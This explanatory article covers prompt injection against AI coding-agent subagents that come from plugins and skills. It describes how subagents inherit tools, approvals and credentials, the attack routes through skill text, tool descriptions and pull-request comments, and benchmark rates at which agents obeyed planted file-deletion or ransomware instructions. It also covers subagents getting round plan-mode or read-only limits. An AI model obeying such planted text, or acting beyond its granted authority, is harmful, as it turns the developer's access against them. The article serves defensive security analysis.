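# Prompt injection through plugins and skills that start subagents, and the effect of inherited privileges

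## What are subagents, skills and plugins, and what can prompt injection do to them?

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text where a language model will read it, and the model treats that text as an instruction. The harm depends on what the software using the model can do. A chatbot that only answers questions can give a manipulated answer, but an AI agent can also edit files, run programs and send data over a network for the attacker.

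Many agents now hand parts of their work to subagents, which are separate model runs. The agent that starts a subagent is its parent. Plugins and skills, often written by strangers, can supply a subagent's instructions, while the parent supplies much of its access. Inherited privilege means any tool, approval, credential or access that a subagent has because its parent had it. An attacker who controls text that the subagent follows can use all of the subagent's inherited privileges.

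### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself, it keeps no memory between calls and cannot open a file or visit a web page. It can output a request to call a tool, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains, but other software has to run the tool. That software, called the agent harness, also builds the model's prompts and enforces permissions. Under the definitions in Anthropic's *Glossary* for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness.

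Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a company's repository, the shared store of a program's source code. The agent can read and edit the repository, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system), use the web, and push code (upload changes to the copy that colleagues work from). The harness assembles a prompt from its own standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and the developer's request. The model outputs a request to run the tests. The harness checks its permission settings, runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and calls the model again. The next request may be to open a file. The cycle continues until the model returns an answer without a tool request. The accumulated text sits in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once.

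A person can step in at the permission check. The session's permission mode determines which actions run without asking the user. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness asks the user for approval. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place, and another mode skips the prompts. Interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode on three of Anthropic's subscription plans, so for many developers no person looks at most actions before they happen. Permission rules add finer control by allowing, denying or asking about a tool call based on the tool's name and arguments. These rules don't take into account provenance, a record of where a piece of text originally came from. A rule that permits pushing code permits it whether the request came from the developer or from a sentence on a web page.

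### Why instructions and data arrive together

When the harness fetches a web page for the model, the page becomes more text in the same prompt as the developer's request. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, who works on platform security at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this weakness with an older one, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's input, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives a sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts the next one, and whether a sentence counts as an order or as material to work on is part of what it predicts.

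Telephone networks once had a comparable defect. They carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could imitate the signals by whistling. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the phone system fixed this with Signaling System 7, a redesign that moved control signals to a separate channel and became a standard in the 1980s.

Language models have had no such redesign. Developers can train a model to trust the system prompt most, then the user's message, then tool output. They can also mark outside material as data, or scan it for attacks. David C regards these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. His argument is about whether protection can be guaranteed, not how often attacks on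 a well-trained model succeed. Even without a complete fix, a model can become much harder to fool.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. The name dates from 2022, and Perez and colleagues showed early on that users could divert an application from its purpose or make it reveal its hidden instructions. This is a minor worry for the developer's coding agent, since the developer has little reason to attack their own machine.

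In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who has no direct access to someone else's model writes instructions into material the model is likely to retrieve. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*. A job applicant, for instance, can hide text in a CV that tells a recruiter's screening model to approve the application. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications they had built on GPT-4. Instructions on a web page affected Bing Chat even when a human visitor could not see them. Injections could also arrive through social media posts, emails, code that a programmer imports from a public repository, or text that a user copies from a website and pastes in. A short injection could also make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

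Greshake and colleagues also observed that an attacker might not have to script each step, because a model given only a goal sometimes chose what to search for or how to persuade the user without further instructions. This matters more for agents than it did for chatbots. These were qualitative demonstrations on the systems of early 2023, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed against a current model. But the paper's central comparison, that processing retrieved text resembles running a stranger's code, was partly figurative for a search assistant and is close to literal for an agent with a shell.

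### Skills, plugins and subagents

Developers extend agents with components that other people have written. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes a format in which the main file opens with a short description that the model uses to judge when the skill is relevant. The rest loads only when the skill is used, so long reference material takes up almost no context until then. For example, a team might write a skill for its pre-release checklist. The format follows an open standard that several AI tools support, and people share skills much as programmers share code libraries. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) points out that the text of a skill enters the agent's reasoning context directly, so a malicious skill can change what the agent does.

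An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI software to outside services such as databases or chat systems. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as before a tool call or after a file edit, and the model does not control whether it runs. A plugin is an installable package that can contain all of these, along with definitions of subagents. According to Anthropic's *Plugins overview*, most Claude Code plugins come from marketplaces, which are catalogues that list plugins and where to fetch them. Once a developer enables a plugin, it is part of every session. The names and descriptions of any skills and subagents that the model is allowed to call are in the model's context on every turn, even when nothing from the plugin runs.

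The contents of a plugin carry two kinds of risk. Hooks and MCP servers are programs that run with the user's own privileges, so a malicious hook is ordinary malware and can do damage without prompt injection. Skills and subagent definitions are mostly prose, which does harm only when a model acts on it. The attacker need not be the plugin's author, because a subagent from a harmless plugin can open a malicious web page.

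A subagent has its own context window and system prompt, and it may have its own set of tools. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a developer or plugin author defines a subagent in Claude Code with a text file that contains a name, a description of when to use it and, optionally, a list of tools. The body of the file becomes the subagent's system prompt. The parent model chooses a subagent by its description and sends it a message describing the task. The subagent then makes its own tool calls and returns a report, which enters the parent's context. A subagent can also start other subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation.

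Developers delegate mostly to keep the parent's context clear. A test run can produce thousands of lines of output when the parent needs only the names of the failed tests, so a subagent can read the output and report just those names. Subagents can also work in parallel, with one studying a program's login code while another reads its database code. A specialised prompt can suit a narrow job better than a general one, and a routine job can run on a cheaper model. Anthropic lists another reason, which is that developers can enforce constraints by limiting a subagent's tools. Delegation therefore does not have to give an attacker more access, because a subagent with fewer tools than its parent can read untrusted text more safely.

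Cai and colleagues distinguish agents that hold a long conversation from agents that start fresh from a fixed prompt, do one task and stop. An attacker can poison a long conversation over many turns. A short-lived agent gives the attacker fewer openings, but if its fixed prompt is malicious, every new copy starts out compromised.

Suppose the developer with the coding agent installs a documentation plugin. The plugin contains a subagent that looks up how a software library works and reports back, so that the main agent can use the library correctly in its code. The subagent needs to read files in the repository and fetch web pages, but it doesn't need to edit anything, run shell commands or push code.

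### The confused deputy and least privilege

This kind of problem, known in computer security as the confused deputy, existed long before language models. Someone who lacks the authority to do something tricks a program that legitimately has it, the deputy, into doing it for them. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (*Operating Systems Review*, October 1988), which tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

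Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. To collect statistics on how people used the programming language, the company gave the compiler permission to write files in the system directory, which held both the statistics file and the billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

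Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to its own directory, but someone with proper access might want output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were also sensitive, and the list would need revising whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when written and became wrong only when someone added the licence. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and could not specify which to use for a given write. He proposes capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing records would have no token for them.

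An agent is in the same position as the compiler, because it holds the developer's authority and reads text written by people who don't. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of confusion in a model. An agent is also easier to misuse than the compiler was, since Tymshare's user had to put a file name in a field meant for file names, while a model may treat any sentence on a web page as a command.

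If nobody can guarantee that the deputy won't be confused, the possible damage depends largely on its privileges. The classic rule is least privilege, one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It requires every program and every user to operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should start with no access and add only what there is a reason to add. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that designers who start with full access and remove some of it will make mistakes that go unnoticed in normal use, because nothing stops working when a program has too much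 access.

Attenuation means applying least privilege to delegation, so that a parent gives its subagent only the part of its own authority that the task needs. This reduces the blast radius, which is everything an attacker can read, change or send once one agent obeys them. The subagent's job description does not limit the blast radius. When a model's output drives tools, David C equates the impact of an injection with the worst that could happen if the attacker were given those tools directly.

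Suppose an attacker has planted instructions in a page that the documentation subagent fetches. If the subagent has only the two tools it needs, the attacker can distort its report to the parent. The attacker may also obtain private source code, because a request for a web page can carry data out. Restricting the subagent's privileges therefore limits the possible damage but doesn't eliminate it. If the subagent has all of its parent's privileges, the same instructions can also let the attacker change the company's program, run commands on the developer's machine and push the result to colleagues.

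A subagent receives authority, context and instruction standing. Authority is the set of tools, approvals and credentials it can act with. Context is the information it starts with or can look up, such as the parent's message, project instructions and stored memory. Instruction standing is the weight the model gives a text because of where the harness places it. For example, a sentence from a plugin's file can rank as a system prompt in the subagent, although the same sentence on a web page would have ranked lowest.

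## What does a subagent receive from its parent?

The file that defines a subagent determines only part of what the subagent can do. The harness takes the rest from the parent's session, under rules that differ between products. Anthropic publishes detailed rules for Claude Code. As of 23 November 2026, they worked as follows.

### Tools

A subagent whose definition has no list of tools gets every tool available to subagents. These are the main conversation's built-in and MCP tools, minus those removed by two filters. The first filter removes tools for managing the session, such as those for asking the user a question or scheduling a later wake-up. The second applies to subagents that run in the background, which is the default, and limits their built-in tools to a fixed set. That set still includes the shell, file reading and editing, and web access, and the second filter doesn't remove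 any MCP tools, so an attacker would lose little to either filter.

If the documentation subagent's definition lists only the tools for reading files and fetching web pages, the subagent has only those tools. If the plugin's author forgets the list, the subagent can also run shell commands, edit the repository and use any service the developer has connected. The plugin would work just as well either way, so nobody would have a reason to notice the omission. Saltzer and Schroeder expected this kind of mistake in systems that grant full access by default.

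A tool list can also be less restrictive than it looks. One of Anthropic's examples is a research subagent that can read, search and run shell commands but has no editing tools. Shell commands can also change files, so this subagent can still do so unless the permission check blocks those commands.

The list works on whole tools, so an author can't use it to let a subagent keep the shell but never push code. An entry that forbids only the push command removes the entire shell. A deny rule in the settings blocks the single command, but it also applies to the main conversation, and in the running example the main agent has to push. The author can instead put a hook in the subagent's own definition to inspect each command before it runs, but Claude Code ignores such hooks in subagents that come from plugins.

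Another field gives a subagent persistent memory. If the author sets it, Claude Code automatically enables the tools for reading, writing and editing files so that the subagent can keep its notes.

### Permission modes and approvals

A subagent's permission mode depends on its parent's. The table combines Anthropic's inheritance rules with the descriptions of each mode in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, as of September 2026.

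| Parent's mode | What runs without asking the user | Mode of the subagent |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Manual | Reads | Its own setting, except bypassPermissions |
| dontAsk | Only tools approved in advance | Its own setting, except bypassPermissions |
| plan | Reads, plus commands the classifier approves where auto mode is available | plan |
| acceptEdits | Reads, file edits and common file commands | acceptEdits |
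| auto | Everything, subject to the classifier's checks | auto |
| bypassPermissions | Almost everything | bypassPermissions |

A subagent with no permission mode of its own takes its parent's. A developer who writes a research subagent for their own project might set it to plan mode so that it can explore but not edit. That works if the session is in Manual mode. If the session is in acceptEdits, auto or bypassPermissions, Claude Code ignores the subagent's setting, so the precaution fails in the sessions where a person checks least. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports that auto mode has been the usual starting mode on three of Anthropic's plans since 14 August 2026.

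In auto mode, the classifier evaluates the subagent's calls too, but it uses the main conversation's allow and block rules, which don't become narrower when the subagent's task is narrow. A short tool list is a firmer limit, because no mode gives a subagent a tool that its definition leaves out. Deny rules also hold in every mode, including bypassPermissions.

Approving a subagent's request can also give its parent permission. When a background subagent needs permission, Claude Code shows the request in the main session and names the subagent. The user can approve that one call. If the user chooses an answer that lasts longer, such as a grant for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies it to the main conversation and every agent in the session, though the user may have meant it only for one subagent with a small job. A message from another agent never counts as the user's approval.

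Other harnesses also share approvals. The change *fix(subagents) share execpolicy by default* made OpenAI's coding agent Codex share approvals by default when users save them in response to a subagent's request. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, keeps saved approvals for the whole project, so they outlast the session. OpenCode's *Permissions* (November 2026) explains that the tool proposes how broad the saved rule will be. A user who chooses to always allow one command for checking a repository's status may save a rule that covers every variant of that command, and some tools propose a rule that covers everything they do. A saved approval never overrides a configured denial.

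### Nesting

Claude Code allows three layers of subagents by default and lets at most 20 subagents run at once. It doesn't limit the total over a session. Resuming a finished subagent doesn't trigger the concurrency check, and sessions in a high-effort setting called ultracode are exempt from the concurrency limit.

These limits control how many agents run, but they don't reduce authority from one layer to the next. A third-layer subagent without a tool list still gets its tools from the main conversation. The main agent's definition can specify which types of subagent it may start, but Claude Code ignores such a list in a subagent's definition. As the rules are written, a reviewer subagent that can only read files and start subagents could therefore start the built-in general-purpose subagent, which has every tool available to subagents. Anthropic recommends not giving a reviewer the tool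 for starting subagents if it should stay read-only.

### Context

An ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context window that doesn't include the conversation so far, the files the parent has read or the skills the parent has used. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers building their own applications on Claude Code's harness, explains that the parent can pass content to such a subagent only through the delegation message.

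The harness also gives the subagent its own system prompt in place of Claude Code's usual one, along with basic details such as the working directory and usually a snapshot of the repository's state. It loads the CLAUDE.md files, in which developers keep standing instructions for the agent. These include files at every level, from the user's personal file to the organisation's, though two built-in research subagents skip them and a subagent's author can switch most of them off. If the subagent's definition lists skills to preload, the harness adds their full text. If the subagent has persistent memory, its system prompt also includes the beginning of its notes from earlier sessions, so text it saved in those notes can return with more authority than it had when the subagent first read it.

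An ordinary subagent can therefore have most of its parent's permissions but very little of its context. It may be able to push code without having seen the conversation in which the developer explained what to push. If the developer said earlier that nobody should change the payment code, the subagent receives that instruction only if the parent repeats it or an instruction file contains it.

A fork is a subagent that copies the parent's conversation. It has the parent's system prompt, message history and model, and exactly the same tools, because neither filter applies to it. If the parent has already read a malicious web page, the fork receives that text too. Forks suit tasks that would need too much background to explain. They are on by default from version 2.1.232 in interactive terminal sessions and from 2.1.302 elsewhere, and the model can start one without the user asking. A fork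 can't start another fork, and a developer can block forks with one deny rule.

The word "fork" has a different meaning in the settings for skills. Claude Code runs a skill marked "context: fork" in a subagent that starts with the skill's text in its context but without the conversation history. Someone who thinks the setting copies the conversation will overestimate how much information the subagent has.

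### How Codex, OpenCode and Deep Agents differ

Deep Agents is a library from LangChain, which makes software for building agents. Deep Agents and the two coding agents differ from Claude Code in what a subagent receives from its parent.

| Product | Child without settings of its own | Child with settings of its own | Starting context | Nesting |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Codex (June 2026) | Parent's sandbox, model, MCP servers and skill settings | Its own settings, unless the user has made a different choice during the session | Parent's retained history by default, according to users who read the source code | One layer, six open threads |
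| OpenCode (November 2026) | All tools, with a prompt before reading files of secrets | Its own rules, which the parent's don't limit | Fresh, plus project instructions | The built-in general subagent can't start others, but a custom one can unless a rule forbids it |
| Deep Agents (file permissions, version 1.10 onwards) | Parent's file permissions | Its own rules, which replace the parent's | – | – |

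Codex relies on a sandbox, which limits what commands can reach, regardless of what the model requests. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a subagent inherits the current sandbox, and an author can give an agent a stricter one, such as read-only access. But Codex reapplies any choice the user has made during the session. If the user started Codex with the option that turns off both approvals and the sandbox, that choice overrides the read-only setting in the agent's file. The precaution therefore fails in the same situation as in Claude Code. Codex is stricter than Claude Code when no person is available to answer, because an action that needs new approval fails.

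*Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) states that a child can't relax the sandbox it inherits. But OpenAI's documentation lets an agent's file set that agent's sandbox, and guarantees only that the user's choices during the session take precedence. It doesn't cover the case where a configuration file makes the parent read-only and the child's file specifies write access.

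Codex also differs in the context it passes on. In a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a user compared two machines with the same set-up. The machine that had started 360 subagents from a long session had used 2.6 times as many tokens as the one that had started 352 from a new session. Another user had Codex examine its own source code and concluded that a new subagent receives the parent's retained history unless the parent asks for less. The copy leaves out the model's reasoning and the records of tool calls. That may keep the raw text of a malicious web page out of the child's context, but the child would still receive anything the parent wrote about the page. Shi's *Codex Source Dive (III)* describes the same three options of no history, a set number of recent turns or all of it, and treats the choice as a trade-off between too little background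 and too much.

Each OpenCode agent, including a custom one, starts with a policy that allows every action without asking, except reading files that usually hold secrets. Authors then remove permissions. In July 2026, OpenCode's *Agents* listed the main coding agent as having to ask by default before reaching outside the project's folder. By November, it listed such access as allowed.

### When a child has more authority than its parent

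In several products, a subagent can have privileges that its parent lacks, even though the term "inheritance" suggests otherwise. Restricting the parent can then provide little protection, because the parent can delegate the forbidden action to the subagent.

In Claude Code, this can happen when the parent is in Manual mode. The parent has to ask before editing a file, but a subagent whose definition specifies acceptEdits doesn't. Until version 2.1.267, a definition could give its subagent bypassPermissions too. A definition can also connect the subagent to an MCP server that the main conversation lacks. Claude Code ignores the permission mode and MCP server settings in subagents supplied by plugins, so these extra privileges come from definitions that the developer, the organisation or the project's repository provides.

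OpenCode's plan mode had a more serious gap. In this mode the agent may study a project and write a plan, but it may not edit the project's files. In the first generation of the software, however, the plan agent could start a general-purpose subagent that was free to edit them. According to comments in OpenCode's regression test, which checks that the fault has not returned, the ban on editing was part of the plan agent's rules, but OpenCode passed on only the session's restrictions. In plan mode the session had none. The most damaging case was a user's own subagent with default permissions, which allowed everything.

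The developers' first repair, merged in 2026, made child agents inherit all of the parent's denials. This broke set-ups in which a coordinating agent denies itself nearly every tool and delegates the work, because the child agents lost those tools too. A second repair passed down only bans on editing. In May, OrShmuel22 (2026) proposed in *fix(task): subagent explicit edit:allow overrides parent edit:deny* that a child's explicit permission to edit should override the parent's ban. Six days later, nobody had reviewed the proposal.

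Both sides had a legitimate use for the editing ban, and OpenCode expressed both uses with the same rule. In plan mode, the user is restricting the whole job, so the ban must also apply to subagents. A coordinator is banned from editing so that it delegates edits to subagents, which must be able to make them. The coordinator's ban is a weak defence against prompt injection, because an attacker who controls the coordinator can have it ask the editing subagent to make the change. The change then goes through unless the subagent refuses or its own permission checks block it.

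In the second generation of OpenCode, a subagent has so far used its own permissions, independent of its parent's. The July 2026 documentation said this was "currently" the case, which left room for a change. By November, the documentation had dropped that word and said that a custom subagent's permissions are not a subset of its parent's. Under the November rules, the plan agent can't edit the project, but its default rules don't stop it from starting the general subagent, which can. A developer can forbid that delegation. OpenCode also offers policies, which no agent's own rules can undo because they apply after all other rules and can only deny.

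The same result is possible in LangChain's Deep Agents. A subagent inherits its parent's file permissions by default, but any permissions the author gives it replace the parent's rules entirely. According to LangChain's reference entry *permissions*, the replacement applies to all of the subagent's tool calls. Suppose the parent may use everything in a workspace folder except one file of passwords. If the author gives the subagent a single rule allowing the workspace, the subagent can use the password file too, though the author may have meant only to confine it to that folder.

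Similar gaps appear elsewhere. In AgentScope, a framework for building agents, subagents started in plan mode don't inherit the read-only limit, which *Plan Mode* lists as a known gap. On the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reported in *Ask mode uses a subagent to bypass restrictions of Ask mode* that a subagent had connected to a database and run requests in a session that was meant to be read-only. The reply confirmed that the restriction should also apply to subagents and mentioned similar reports. In Google's Gemini CLI, rules registered for subagents took priority over plan mode's denials. In February, jerop (2026) submitted a change that gave the denials priority.

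A more cautious rule is easy to state. Let P be the set of actions the parent may take, and D the set that the child's definition allows. A specification from Grida, which makes an open-source design tool, gives the child their intersection:

$$C = P \cap D$$

The child can do only what both sets allow. If it starts its own child with definition D′, that child gets P ∩ D ∩ D′, so authority can shrink at each step but never grow. In the second generation of OpenCode, the child gets D, even where D is larger than P. In Claude Code, the child of a parent in acceptEdits, auto or bypassPermissions mode runs in the parent's mode, even if the child's definition specifies a stricter one. An intersection rules out a coordinator that can't edit but delegates to an agent that can. The coordinator would need editing authority it never uses itself, or a person would have to grant the editor's authority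 separately.

### Credentials

A developer's machine usually holds secrets that no subagent definition mentions, including API keys, which identify a customer or an account to an online service, and connections where the developer is already logged in. Programmers often store keys in environment variables, which are named values that a program normally passes to every other program it starts. If the developer launches a coding agent from a terminal that holds a key for the company's cloud account, shell commands requested by either the agent or its subagents will normally have the key too, unless the harness filters it out.

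Shi found that a Codex subagent inherits its parent's working directory, sandbox, approval policy, permission profile and environment variable policy, along with a snapshot of the parent's shell. Shi defends this as a matter of correctness, since a subagent that ran its tests in a different folder or under different rules might get results that don't apply to the parent's work. The argument is good for folders and execution rules, but weaker for keys, since many tests don't need access to the company's cloud account. One advantage of inheriting the environment variable policy is that a filter the developer has set for the parent also protects the subagent.

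A subagent can use a logged-in connection without any secret passing through the model. An MCP server for a database or a chat service may act through an account that the developer connected earlier. A Claude Code subagent without a tool list receives that server's tools, and if its definition refers to the server by name, it shares the parent's existing connection. Codex also passes on the parent's MCP servers when the agent's file doesn't mention any. The service receives requests from the developer's account and ordinarily cannot distinguish those sent by a documentation subagent.

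An attacker who gets a subagent to send out a key can use it from another machine until someone revokes it. If the subagent has only its parent's connection, the attacker has to act through the subagent while it is running, but can still read or change anything the account can reach.

By default, OpenCode prompts the user for approval before its file-reading tool opens files that contain secrets. This protection is partial because OpenCode checks shell commands against a separate set of rules, and its base policy allows them. Claude Code can give a subagent a separate working copy of the repository, which helps keep its edits away from the developer's files but doesn't give the subagent separate accounts or keys.

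A single line in a Claude Code subagent's definition can withhold every MCP tool, and leaving out the shell removes the easiest way to read environment variables. Keys stored in the repository's files are harder to protect because the documentation subagent has to read files there.

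## How can an attacker reach a subagent's prompt through a plugin or skill?

The documentation subagent in the running example starts with a system prompt from the plugin's author and a message from its parent. As it works, it adds web pages, repository files and perhaps the text of a skill to its context. An attacker who controls any of this text may be able to direct the subagent. How hard that is depends on who supplies the text and when the harness loads it.

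An attacker can publish a malicious package and wait for developers to install it, or take over a package that people already use, as happened with the developer tools Amazon Q, Nx and Cline. An attacker can also reach a subagent without a package by planting text where it will read it, such as on a web page or in a comment on a proposed code change.

### Six routes into the prompt

The table shows the main routes in Claude Code.

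| Text | When and where it loads | What the attacker must do |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Subagent definition in a plugin | The body becomes the system prompt when the subagent starts | Publish the plugin or compromise it later |
| Skill that runs in a subagent | The body becomes the subagent's task | Publish or compromise the skill, or get it into the repository |
| Skill preloaded into a subagent | The full text enters the context at the start | Publish or compromise the skill, or get it into the repository |
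| Template or reference file in a skill | When an agent opens it, or when the parent copies it into a delegation message | Publish the skill, or change one file in it |
| Description of an MCP tool | When the harness shows the model the tool | Run the server, or compromise it later |
| Web pages, files and messages | When the subagent reads them | Only plant the text |

A plugin's subagent definition gives an attacker the most direct control over a subagent's prompt. The system prompt in the definition loads only if the subagent runs, so the attacker also needs a description that leads the parent agent to choose it. Repositories can contain subagent definitions too, so someone who gets one merged into a shared project can supply a subagent's system prompt to colleagues who use Claude Code there, without publishing anything.

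A skill can instead supply the subagent's task. Normally the parent agent writes the delegation message and may leave out or rephrase what it has read, but when a skill runs in a subagent, the skill's text replaces that message. According to Anthropic, the skill's author also chooses which type of subagent runs it. If the author names none, Claude Code uses the general-purpose subagent, which has every tool available to subagents.

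Preloaded skills let an attacker reach a subagent whose own definition contains nothing malicious. A subagent's author can list up to 32 skills to load at the start, and other people may maintain some of them. A change to one of those skills changes what the subagent reads, without any edit to the subagent's own file. A subagent can also find and load skills while it works, so leaving the list empty does not remove the risk. Anthropic's remedy is to withhold the tool that loads skills.

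Skills often keep templates and reference material in separate files, which a reviewer who reads only the main file will miss. If the parent agent fills in a template and sends it to a subagent, the template's text arrives as part of the parent's request. A skill's folder can also contain scripts, which Claude Code usually runs without loading their contents, so a script's code may never appear in the model's context.

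An MCP server describes each of its tools to the model, which uses the descriptions to choose which tool to call. *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial*, by the consultancy Rubinlake, relays Microsoft's account of tool poisoning, in which an attacker puts instructions in these descriptions. The tool's behaviour may change after the user has approved it. Someone who runs a remote server can change a description without updating the plugin that connects to it. The documentation subagent avoids this route if its definition lists only the tools for reading files and fetching pages.

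In the last route, an attacker plants instructions in text that a legitimate subagent reads, so no malicious plugin or skill is needed. Claude Code makes this harder for web pages. According to Anthropic, for most web fetches a separate model call reads the page, and the agent receives that call's answer instead of the raw text. The answer could still include a planted instruction, and files in the repository do not go through this step.

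### What a skill can request

Besides giving instructions, a skill can let the agent use certain tools without asking the user. Its "allowed-tools" field lists these tools, and the approval lasts from when the skill loads until the user's next message. Unlisted tools remain available under the usual rules. The user's deny and ask rules still take precedence over the approval. The skill's instructions stay in the conversation after the approval expires.

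A skill's file can also contain shell commands, which Claude Code runs and replaces with their output before the model sees the text. This gives the skill current information, but it also means the model cannot refuse the commands. Claude Code never shows the user an approval prompt for them. Outside auto mode, it checks them against the permission rules and cancels the skill if any command lacks approval. The skill's author can grant that approval in the skill itself, through "allowed-tools". In auto mode, Claude Code passes an unapproved command to the model to run, and the classifier can then check it. In some cases, including when a skill runs in a subagent whose type its author has chosen, Claude Code cancels the skill instead.

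Inserted output can also give planted text more authority. One of Anthropic's example skills summarises a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project. Claude Code fetches the changed lines and the comments, inserts them into the skill's text, and gives the result to a subagent as its task. The skill itself isn't malicious, but on a public project anyone may be able to write comments, so an attacker may only need to post one. The comment then reaches the subagent as part of its task, whereas it would have arrived as tool output, the lowest instruction level, if the subagent had fetched it itself.

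Two features of the example limit the damage. Claude Code inserts the output as plain text and does not search it for further commands, so a comment cannot make the harness run anything directly. The example also uses a built-in research subagent that has no file-editing tools. But the example's "allowed-tools" field approves every command in GitHub's command-line program, including those that make changes on GitHub.

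A skill can also register hooks, which start when someone invokes the skill and keep running for the rest of the session, even after the tool approvals have expired. Through settings that individual users cannot override, an organisation can switch off the commands in skills or ignore the "allowed-tools" field in project and personal skills.

### What a plugin adds

A plugin can define hooks and MCP servers for the whole session. Its hooks also run inside subagents, including those from other plugins. A hook that runs before a tool call can block the call, make Claude Code ask the user, or approve the call without prompting the user. The user's deny and ask rules override this approval, and in plan mode it has no effect on edits.

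A more powerful kind of plugin, called a mod, contains hooks written as JavaScript functions. It can approve a tool call that the user's deny rules forbid, even though those rules apply in every permission mode. By default, a mod cannot do this on a machine with settings managed by an organisation or in a session with a Team or Enterprise login, but an individual developer may not have this protection. A call that a mod approves in auto mode also usually skips the classifier.

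Plugins can affect the main conversation too. Anthropic's *Plugins reference* lists two settings that Claude Code accepts from a plugin. One of them, "agent", makes the main conversation run as a named subagent, whose prompt replaces Claude Code's usual system prompt. A plugin can also require other plugins, so a developer who reviews one package may have to review several.

Prompt injection matters most when an attacker controls only the prose in a plugin, for instance because the maintainer accepted a stranger's changes to a subagent definition. An attacker who also controls the plugin's hooks and servers has little need for it.

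### How often malicious skills work

Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Skill-Inject*. They inserted malicious instructions into 23 skills for tasks such as document editing, machine learning and payments, and paired them with realistic user requests to make 202 test cases. In 76 cases the instruction was plainly harmful, such as one to delete the file system or encrypt the user's files for ransom. In the other 126, the harm depended on context. For example, copying each finished document to a certain server is a sensible backup if the company owns the server, but theft if it doesn't. They tested agents in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

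The table gives the results for plainly harmful instructions. The second column shows how often the agent carried out an instruction in a single run. The third shows how many instructions succeeded at least once when the researchers tried each one at five places in the skill's file.

| Model | Single run | At least once in five positions |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
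| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |

The two columns use different sets of instructions and different automatic graders, so the gap between them only roughly measures how much extra attempts help an attacker. The differences between models are easier to interpret. Anthropic's smallest model resisted best and its mid-sized one did much worse, so a larger model was not reliably safer. All three companies have since released newer models, and these rates may not apply to them.

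Context-dependent instructions succeeded more often. With no security policy in the prompt, their success rate ranged from 41% for Haiku 4.5 to 79% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these cases were ambiguous, since an agent that makes an unexplained backup may be doing what its user wants, so the researchers also tested a system prompt with a warning that the action broke the rules. The warning lowered the average rate for three models from 46.8% to 26.1%. When the attacker could also write one sentence in the skill's description, the average rose to 43.7% despite the warning, removing most of its benefit.

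The harness shows a skill's description to the model before anyone uses the skill, and in these tests descriptions were part of the system prompt. Reviewers can easily overlook a description because it looks like a catalogue entry.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the harmful action was in a script rather than in prose. The success rate rose from 53.7% to 62.8% for plainly harmful instructions and from 53.8% to 71.8% for context-dependent ones. In many of these cases, the model ran the script without reading it.

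Schmotz and colleagues tested main agents, so their figures apply to subagents only by analogy. A subagent may do worse on context-dependent instructions because it starts without the parent's conversation. If the developer told the parent which servers the company has approved, the subagent may be unable to tell that a backup is going to an unapproved one.

The figures may also understate what a determined attacker could do, since Schmotz and colleagues used simple attacks. *SkillJect* (2026) found that attacks refined by an automated system succeeded substantially more often than naively inserted instructions or earlier handwritten attacks. But a harmful skill has no effect unless the agent selects it. *Surviving the Router* (2026) includes this step by making a poisoned skill compete for selection in a pool of about 80,000 skills. Of the benchmark's 75 tasks, 51 need more than one skill.

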